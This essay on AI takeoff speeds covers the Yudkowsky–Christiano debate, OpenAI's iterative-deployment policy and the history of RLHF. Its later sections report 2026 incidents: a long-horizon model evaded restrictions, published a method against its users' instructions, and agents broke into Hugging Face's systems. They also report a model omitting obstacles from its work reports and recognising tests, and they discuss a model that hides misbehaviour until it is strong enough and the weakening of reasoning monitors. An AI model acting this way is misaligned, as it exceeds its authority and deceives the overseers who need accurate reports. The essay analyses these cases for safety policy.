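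Rohin Shah and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, took up this point after the main debate. Shah reasoned from the history of technology. If roughly one invention in twenty had a large and immediate impact, he would start with a 5% chance that AI will, and he saw no feature of AI that should move him far from that. Bensinger thought this was the wrong comparison. He argued that general intelligence has already taken over the planet once, so when people know they are building it, the fact that the first telescope had no such effect hardly matters. Shah replied that an unusual comparison would make sense if AI worked on entirely new principles, as nuclear bombs did, but he didn't see why a human brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network.

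Christiano's reply weakens the analogy a good deal. Alexander concluded that people shouldn't rely much on it, and complained that Yudkowsky kept returning to it after saying that everyone should stop using analogies. But Shah and Bensinger got closer to the real disagreement, which is over whether neural networks are already a weak version of general intelligence. If they are, the "slightly worse version" exists and has been improving for years. If they are something shallower, as Yudkowsky thought in 2021, their smooth improvement is little evidence of when general intelligence will arrive.

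### Whether competition fills the gaps

Christiano's case depends on people noticing valuable opportunities and taking them early. Yudkowsky thinks they often don't. He pointed out that a Covid-19 vaccine could be designed in a day, yet rich countries still hadn't rushed to build more vaccine factories. During the conversation, share prices were falling sharply over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, and he had read about those troubles weeks earlier. Traders can make money by acting a day early, so if even they react that late, he saw no reason to trust AI investors to see profits coming years in advance.

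Christiano noted that the American market had drifted down 2.5% over the previous two weeks and then fallen 1.5%, and left readers to draw their own lesson. The exchange isn't very useful, because investors can miss a particular shock and still put a lot of money into a visibly profitable industry. Christiano's argument mostly depends on that investment. The unreliability of markets does weaken a suggestion from a reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* to watch the share prices of Google and similar companies, since investors might respond to AI's potential before it affects economic output.

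The game of Go provides better evidence because progress in it can be measured. Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, as a clear break in the trend. Christiano measured the change using Elo ratings, which convert the gap between two players into a chance of winning. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. A later DeepMind system was about 3,200 points stronger than the programs of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, putting the system 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware it used while playing, and some more because systems that learn by playing themselves tend to get inflated ratings. Christiano first estimated the lead at about five or six years and later revised it to about ten.

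He attributes the sudden progress in Go to how few people had worked on it seriously. When a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, it could make years of progress at once. He expects trillions of dollars to go into AI before the critical stage, which would leave few easy improvements for a newcomer to find. He also said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the money arrived very suddenly, for instance if research spending went from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

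Yudkowsky objects that money doesn't spread evenly across a field. Plenty of companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no comparable team was building that particular kind of program. A trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive system comes from an unusual part of the field, where one group spends $1 billion before anyone else has spent $100 million. A commenter on the debate noticed a related weakness in Christiano's rule that crowded fields progress smoothly, which is that whether a field counts as crowded depends on where one draws its boundaries. Small start-ups regularly beat large companies in crowded industries, and one can always say afterwards that the start-up's part of the industry was uncrowded.

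In 2025 Steven Byrnes based his case for a sudden takeoff on this possibility, arguing that a new paradigm, a different kind of AI, would replace the current one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated their case for a jump the same year, and two reviewers, Clara Collier and Will MacAskill, argued for continuity instead.

A new paradigm causes a jump only if the new method stays weak or unnoticed until it is about to overtake the old one, and then improves too quickly for anyone to copy it. Christiano allowed for new paradigms in 2021, but he expected people to start using a new method while it was still slightly worse than the old one, because they would see it catching up. The early history of deep learning supports his view. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous, changed researchers' minds very quickly, but the big investments came later, as companies scaled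 the idea up and the results became less surprising.

That history might not repeat itself if an obscure prototype could improve itself, which AlexNet could not do. Such a prototype may not need the years of outside investment that turned earlier prototypes into industries. Much of Yudkowsky's case for the odd corner depends on this possibility.

### Smooth on which graph?

Even with the same data, the two sides would disagree about which trend to look at. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its IQ grows at the same rate in the year it goes from 5 to 15 as in the year it goes from 66 to 200, but the earlier year produces a paper in a minor journal and the later one changes everything in society.

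A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers had long measured language models by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better. Matthew Barnett pointed out that on one standard collection of text the GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend. Gwern Branwen, who writes about the scaling of AI, answered that the score couldn't be used to tell what the models could do. He argued that nothing about a score of 0.80 (in the related unit he was using) explains why a model becomes useful there when it was nearly useless at 0.90 and a toy at 0.95. He thought OpenAI's own researchers could not have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at about a billion parameters.

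Branwen also objected to trend lines because a long smooth trend often consists of many separate inventions, each of which improves quickly and then levels off. The trend continues only if somebody finds the next invention in time, so its past smoothness is no guarantee. This is a good reason to doubt that a trend will go on forever, but not much reason to expect a jump, because a missing invention would slow progress.

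Yudkowsky found all this misleading, because people point to a smooth line that nobody cares about and then expect the things they do care about to be smooth as well. Christiano answered that he would happily predict gradual change in money, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky preferred, and that if none of those captured what mattered, Yudkowsky should name something that did.

Yudkowsky rejected money for the same reason he rejects world output: regulation holds useful things back. He thinks modern economies reward cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. Someone who invented a slightly better digital currency would have run into the law, while Bitcoin got around it and grew to be worth a trillion dollars. He thinks better houses, medicines and aeroplanes would all have to wait for permission. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining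 equipment and everything that goes into a data centre, and thought it improbable that every country would refuse all of them.

Christiano has the stronger argument here, since it is hard to credit a theory with successes if no measurement could count against it. But Branwen's point matters for safety work. The late-time value in the calculation, *v*, is high only if researchers can study systems that behave somewhat like the dangerous ones. For that, the worrying abilities themselves, such as deception or skill at AI research, have to appear in a weak form first. A steady fall in perplexity isn't enough, and nobody had a trend line for those abilities in 2021.

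### When AI improves AI

Yudkowsky's most fundamental reason for expecting a jump is that AI will one day do the research that improves AI. He illustrated this with computer chips in a half-imaginary argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. When human engineers did the work, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. Yudkowsky asked whether a doubling would still take that long if the engineers thought a million times faster. The simple answer is that it would take 47 seconds, the time they would need to do a year and a half of thinking. Factories and experiments would make it longer in practice, but nobody would expect the old trend to continue.

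Christiano agrees that this leads to runaway growth, but he thinks it will start slowly, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He counts coding assistants as an early form of AI that improves AI. He expects that at some point humans and AI together will make progress twice as fast as humans would alone. It might take another six months to double the speed again, then three months, and so on.

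The arithmetic of this is worth following. Suppose the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before. If *q* is less than 1, all the doublings together take

*T* / (1 − *q*)

With *T* = 12 months and *q* = 0.5, the doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of 24 months. Progress is continuous throughout, yet the whole process finishes in two years or, more realistically, reaches some physical limit before then. If *q* is above 1, for example because the easy discoveries run out, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion.

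Alexander describes two opposing effects on *q*. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next, which lowers *q*, but the easiest improvements are found first, which raises it. Some research on science in general finds that the rate of discovery stays constant while the number of researchers grows exponentially, so the second effect is strong in most fields, though he thought other factors were outweighing it in AI.

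He also found the comparison with a nuclear pile confusing. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, and the reaction dies if too few replace them. An AI's improvements don't decay, so any AI that can keep finding them will eventually improve substantially, and only the time it takes is uncertain.

Yudkowsky again used evolution to argue about timing. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building simple AI systems in about 10,000 years, which is very short in evolutionary terms. By analogy, AI that is mediocre at improving itself might appear only a month or an hour before AI that is great at it. Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds. If it improves gradually, it should overtake them when it is about as fast as they are, and he expected a doubling at that point to take something like a year.

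Yudkowsky's result holds only if AI that is better than a coding assistant still contributes almost nothing to research until it can do everything. Alexander doubted this, because in many laboratories interns do most of the work and a brilliant professor solves the few problems they can't. So a researcher can be capable of doing two-thirds of the research but not all of it. Alexander compared the situation to walking across a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. A cliff may be just out of sight, but anyone who claims there is one should have specific evidence.

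Tom Davidson's position is between those of the two men. He forecasts that AI will take three years to go from 20% of human jobs to all of them, which is continuous progress but still alarming. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

The main obstacle to the tenfold speed-up in software progress that Davidson has suggested is the computing power needed for experiments. If half the time on a typical project is spent waiting for experiments to run, AI that did the other half instantly would only double the project's speed. For a tenfold speed-up, waiting must take up no more than a tenth of the time, or AI must find ways to learn the same things from fewer or smaller experiments. People who expect the tenfold speed-up think AI will find those ways. Whether they are right depends on details of how AI laboratories work, and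 general arguments about whether progress is smooth don't settle it.

In 2021, Yudkowsky raised an extreme form of the bottleneck by asking whether Christiano's doubling would ever happen if AI sped up everything in research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the field's overall output, given whatever bottlenecks exist, and that his forecast would be wrong if human gatekeepers held that output back permanently. He also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day became willing. His forecast of continuous progress therefore depends on people using each system for research roughly as soon as it can help.

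### The Olympiad bet

The two men tried hard to find something they disagreed about that would happen before the end of the world, and they came up with the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gives teams of pre-university students six very difficult problems each year. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

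Christiano published the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually number six. He had first thought gold was much more than five years away, but within a week he raised his probability after looking at old problems and at how few points a gold medal sometimes requires.

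Both of them thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result could show only that one had been less wrong. Yudkowsky had called it twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two equally and took the bet at face value would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, a gain of one "bit" of credit. Without a gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Christiano later agreed that it would be reasonable for people to change their views less than this, since each had spent only a few hours on the question.

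In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad. Each company's system got full marks on the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025). Earlier that month, traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had put the chance at 45%. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement, so Yudkowsky won. Christiano had given AI a 4% chance of solving the kind of problem that both systems missed.

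Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold might raise his estimate of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors set the pace more than the steady scaling of models does. That update is slightly larger than the one bit, which would double the odds and raise 30% to 46%. He also said a gold might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he judged that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He added that his forecast for a gold had been low partly because he overestimated how hard the problems were, a common mistake about tasks in one's own field.

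But the bet was about *when* AI would reach gold, and the dispute is about whether it gets there in a jump. In April 2024, one AI system solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 25.9. That July, DeepMind announced a silver-medal score across all subjects. In May 2025, according to *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, Google reported that the forerunner of its gold-medal system had solved a "medium-hard" problem from the American olympiad. Epoch AI concluded that systems had already been performing at about this level. So although AI reached gold sooner than Christiano expected, it did so through much the kind of steps he expects.

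Even that is weak evidence for continuity. Christiano had warned in 2022 that little could be learned about continuity from the result, because few people had invested in theorem proving, its economic value was low, and there was hardly any trend to extend. His general claim is about fields where many people work and a lot of money is invested. He also regretted that most people in deep learning would probably have agreed with Yudkowsky on this question or given a probability above 16%, which makes the question a poor test of anything distinctive in Yudkowsky's view.

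### What both of them predicted

In Alexander's summary, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect everything to grow at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky expects that growth to end with everyone suddenly dying. Both would therefore expect benchmark scores to rise evenly from year to year and products to improve steadily before takeoff, so these trends can do little to settle which of them is right.

Asked what the world might look like in ten years without a dangerous AI, Yudkowsky mentioned self-driving cars, far better coding tools, and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions, and said none of it would surprise him much. Christiano guessed that income from OpenAI's coding model Codex might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap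 within two.

A coding tool whose income doubled year after year would therefore be slight evidence for Christiano's view, because he had predicted that outcome specifically, while Yudkowsky had spread his probability over many outcomes. Christiano's main complaint about the debate was that Yudkowsky kept saying AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised the gradualists, but hadn't himself made forecasts beforehand that could have failed.

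A few observations would distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's. Christiano thinks it very likely that the world economy will grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this was possible under his model, but that if AI clearly caused the growth, he would accept it as a sign of Christiano's world. He also thought it unlikely that AI would bring in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment before the world ended. Christiano said in 2021 that he would have been wrong if AI was remaking the solar system by 2025. More realistic evidence against his view would be a small group with an unfashionable method suddenly overtaking a rich and crowded industry on something the industry badly wanted.

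Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on economic growth. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could collect only shortly before the end of the world. Slow adoption could also produce such a jump, even if AI itself had improved gradually.

People who followed the debate moved slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. Forecasters on Metaculus lowered their estimated chance that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first by about 4 points to 69%, so they still thought Christiano more likely to be right. In a small survey that used a nine-point scale, where 9 meant full agreement with Yudkowsky, the typical reader moved from the middle to 7.

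Yudkowsky thinks his conclusion would hold even if progress were continuous, which may be the most important thing he said for decisions about safety work. He imagined many competitors following a well-known route to AGI in small, profitable steps, and thought everyone would still die. He doesn't expect warning signs to help. An early system might learn to avoid actions its operators would dislike, and they would be pleased with how well it behaved. If they got scared and stopped, someone else would go ahead. In the terms of the calculation, he thinks late time is worth little even if there is plenty of it, so persuading him that progress is continuous wouldn't be enough to make him favour a speed-up.

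## Releasing AI systems step by step

OpenAI has justified its release policy by taking a side in the dispute over continuity. Under this policy, called iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches how it fails and how people misuse it, and corrects what it can. Schools, businesses and governments meanwhile get used to it, and then OpenAI releases a slightly stronger one. The company wants to avoid years of private development that end in one enormously powerful system, which would have to be safe at the first attempt.

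OpenAI made this argument in a 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan well without studying real systems, and that repeatedly releasing systems and quickly correcting problems would work better. It also said a gradual transition would give people time to write regulations and decide what they wanted while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race.

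OpenAI restated the case in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If a decisive moment is coming, the only way to prepare is to practice by treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI said it initially held back its 2019 language model, GPT-2, for this reason. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test because people who expected a sudden jump thought it was harmful, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

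OpenAI changed its mind earlier than this suggests, since the 2023 statement already described the first AGI as a point on a continuum. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also objected to the company's account of GPT-2. According to The Decoder, he argued that GPT-2's staged release was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the care. Fortune (2025) reported a more serious complaint, that under the approach on the new page, OpenAI would lean towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

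Brundage's complaint about evidence matters more than the history. Someone can believe progress is continuous and still think a company should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

The word "continuous" also caused trouble. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data. But a trend can be steep, and if each release is a big step up, the last system may be a poor guide to the next even when progress is exactly on trend.

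### What has to be true for it to work

Iterative deployment reduces risk only if four things hold:

- The next system resembles the last one closely enough for the lessons to carry over.
- Failures show up before they are catastrophic.
- Developers, and the institutions around them, act on what they see.
- Releasing a system doesn't speed up rivals by more than the learning is worth.

A lesson from one release can apply to a system built days later if the two are similar enough, so progress has to be continuous but doesn't have to be slow. People who expect a jump object that a safe release is weak evidence about a system past a threshold. The hardest case is Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it can hide everything it does. Years of good conduct in public use wouldn't distinguish that AI from a safe one, because both would behave well.

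OpenAI concedes part of this in its 2025 page, which calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Its chief scientist goes further in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023. He also worries that smarter models will face situations increasingly unlike their training, where the values developers taught them may not carry over.

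Lessons from earlier systems can also stop applying without a sudden jump in capabilities. OpenAI has mainly checked whether its models are behaving by monitoring the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. A defender of iterative deployment can fairly reply that OpenAI noticed the decline because it was gradual. That warning is useful, but it didn't give the company a replacement method.

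Failures will show up early only if dangerous abilities such as deception improve continuously, as well as benchmark scores. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), describes the hope for a fire alarm, a failure frightening enough to make governments and researchers respond. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to blackmail users, but everyone laughed it off because nobody was hurt. A stronger system might at some point do something that people take seriously. Alexander thought it would be much better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before. If a threshold separates harmless failures from fatal ones, the warning may never come, or may come too late for anyone to act on it.

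The speed of progress matters even when progress is continuous, because acting on what one sees takes time. Suppose it takes a year to understand a failure, correct it and change the relevant rules. With one release a year, the correction is ready for the next system, but with six, it is ready only for a system six steps later, which may be very different even if each step was small.

Alexander's main objection to the 2023 statement was that OpenAI didn't leave enough time between releases. A company that took gradualism seriously, he argued, would release a system and wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot the following February, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought OpenAI was gradualist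 only in the sense that it wasn't doing all its research in secret and releasing the results at once. The alignment researchers he had spoken to said existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle.

OpenAI's own forecast raises a further difficulty. The company wrote in 2023 that even if the transition to AGI starts slowly, it expects the final stages to go quite quickly. Developers would then have the least time to release systems and correct mistakes when those mistakes could do the most harm. OpenAI answered that the leading developers might have to slow down together at critical moments. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggested that studying real systems could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. Iterative deployment therefore depends on an agreement to slow down that did not exist when OpenAI adopted the approach.

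### The cost of a release

A release earns money and attracts attention whether or not its lessons apply to later systems. ChatGPT's effect on investment is the usual example. Alexander thought OpenAI's research had also failed to secure a lasting lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models a few months after OpenAI, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. He wrote that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they reduce the time left to prepare. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which left researchers eight years to prepare instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and the change in their forecast doesn't separate the effect of releases from other causes.

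Whether a release is worth the speed-up it causes depends on both how continuous and how slow takeoff is. In Christiano's break-even case, the speed-up does no net harm, so anything the release teaches is a gain. Suppose instead that a jump is coming and that time just before it is worth no more than time now. If a release brings AI forward by two months, then even if half of that time is regained later, the release has to teach as much as a month of ordinary safety work would. Its lessons are also less likely to apply to the system that matters.

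Defenders of iterative deployment reply that withholding a system also has a downside. If a laboratory takes a step forward every six months but releases nothing for two years, the public faces four steps at once instead of one at a time. The same thing happens if the laboratory never releases anything but a rival with similar technology does. Governments that had seen only the old system would suddenly have to deal with one that is four steps ahead.

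This is a good argument against developing AI in secret, but a much weaker one against developing it slowly, because a laboratory that delays building its next system isn't accumulating unreleased progress that would reach the public all at once. To argue against waiting, OpenAI needs another reason, such as careless rivals who would overtake it, or its claim that reaching AGI sooner would leave less spare computing power for a sudden advance. The argument also concerns only the gap between what laboratories have and what the public has seen. If the technology itself advances suddenly, earlier releases don't make that advance any smaller, although a public that already knew AI well might respond to it faster.

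### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

The best recent evidence for step-by-step release comes from a model OpenAI built to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods. When the company gave its own staff limited access, the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and reported back. OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had missed this. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it.

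*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

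It did, though for a narrower practice than the 2025 page defends, because OpenAI learned all this from its own employees, without selling the model to anyone. If careful internal use can reveal failures that tests miss, developers can learn some of the same lessons without the revenue and publicity of a public release. Employees are unlikely to try fraud or find the odd uses that millions of customers would, so developers can still learn more from a public release, but the case for one has to rest on those extra lessons.

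Even internal use had a side effect on capabilities. The model once posted an improved training method to a public contest, although its users had told it to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7, also used the method and credited it. Not much was at stake, since the contest was about training a small language model in as few steps as possible, but the incident shows that a developer has little control over who benefits from an idea once it is public.

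In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This breach is harder to fit into the theory because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot". On a favourable reading, the label fits, because AI agents did something alarming while they were still far too weak to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and paused some of its training. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published investigations of the agents' behaviour, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. This is roughly the response that proponents of the fire-alarm argument hope for. The public also learned a good deal about a model that had never been on sale, so disclosure can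 provide some of the benefits that OpenAI expects from release.

On the unfavourable reading, the harm came too early for iterative deployment to help. The method assumes that a system first affects the outside world when it is released, and that a company can hold it back if it isn't ready. In this case, a model broke into an outside company's systems though nobody had decided to release it. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't confined to one careless laboratory.

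Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that more than a month before the breach, an internal team had seen agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later admitted that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

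The failures appeared in a mild form first, as someone who expects continuous progress would predict, but people didn't act on them. When the breach happened, staff were already using the long-horizon model again under its new safeguards, but OpenAI hadn't applied the lesson to the tests where the breach occurred. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal use and its most advanced training runs, which it had considered the riskiest, and hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. If a lesson can fail to spread between two parts of one company within weeks, it is optimistic to expect whole societies to absorb one between releases.

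Then in late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced public model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope or how it told users about the work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. This time it acted on a problem before it reached the public, while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers. Supporters of iterative deployment can reasonably count that as a success.

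It is less clear how much the delay fixed. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with GPT-6. Mowshowitz thought the similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to get harder.

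The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one. This strengthens the argument for learning from real use, but it also makes it more dangerous to rely on tests to decide whether real use is safe.

### Moving the checks ahead of release

OpenAI has responded by checking models earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company says these requirements slow its releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model.

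Requiring good evidence of safety before developers train or test a system brings back some of the caution that OpenAI associated with the discontinuous view in 2025. People who still expect smooth progress can support this requirement, because testing a capable model can harm outsiders even if the model is only slightly better than its predecessor. But developers can't count on iterative deployment to meet the requirement, because a system's public release comes after its training and testing.

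Whether developers will keep acting on what they see depends partly on their competitors. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, but that neither company was stopping. On 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. One of its reasons was that its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which makes it harder for the company to pause again at the next warning.

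## Training models on human preferences

Of OpenAI's releases, critics complain most about ChatGPT, which owes part of its success to safety research. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, which Christiano and others developed because people often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano and several critics argued about whether that research had made the world safer.

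### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earns it a reward. Programmers can easily define the reward for winning at chess, but not for cleaning a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn the reward from human comparisons. A contractor watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The team trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then used its scores as the reward for training the robot or game player. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the robot a backflip, which anyone can recognise but few people could demonstrate by steering a robot's joints.

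The reward model gives every output a score. If outputs A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Elo ratings work in the same way.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied this to language in three steps, each of which makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell:

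- Contractors write good answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. GPT-3 had learned only to continue a text, so it might follow a question with more questions. After this step, the model tries to answer.
- Contractors rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trains the reward model on the rankings. OpenAI decides what the contractors look for, so it can discourage insults and invented facts, which harm users and also put off business customers.
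- The model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training pushes the model towards higher scores. It gets practice on questions for which nobody has written an answer. InstructGPT even learned to follow some instructions in other languages, though nearly all its examples were in English.

The last step needs a limit because a model that trains too hard against a reward model can end up writing nonsense that scores well, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from what it would have written before this step.

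Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, yet it pleased users more than making the model a hundred times larger did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at the time, improving the alignment of existing models was a better investment than training bigger ones. They welcomed the low cost because companies might not bother with an expensive safety method, but it would worry a critic of capability externalities.

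OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT in the same way, except that the human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people, perhaps with help from other AIs, rate its actions by how much they expect to like the results, and to train it to do what they rate highly. He always expected problems with this, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to stop anyone correcting it. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so he thought someone had to get the simple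 version working before the deeper problems would interest them.

He also thought that basic solutions make research on harder problems more convincing. A warning that RLHF will eventually fail subtly won't persuade many people if nobody has tried RLHF and models still have obvious faults. Once the method exists, researchers can test for the predicted failure.

Several more ambitious proposals need the same kind of training. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides who has the better case. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of another AI. In both, a model has to learn from a judge whose time is scarce and expensive, and RLHF is a way to train it. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a project on summarising whole books, where raters can't easily check a summary without reading the book.

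Christiano's remaining argument was about overhang, meaning untapped abilities. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He also preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because slow growth in spending now leaves room for very fast growth later. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of holding RLHF back.

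In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about how much he had sped up AI. He thought he had been among the hundred people who did most to speed it up between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He estimated that his work, including his work on early language models, contributed a few tenths of a percent of progress, which might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

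Christiano admitted that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. This weakens the defence of RLHF, because the work it was supposed to make possible mostly had to wait for stronger models. Safety researchers could perhaps have left RLHF to others and worked on something that was already useful with small models. Christiano considered this the best argument that his work had achieved little.

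### How much ChatGPT sped things up

Christiano published his defence on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, was baffled by the claim that RLHF didn't matter much commercially. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and made OpenAI more valuable. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he thought was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

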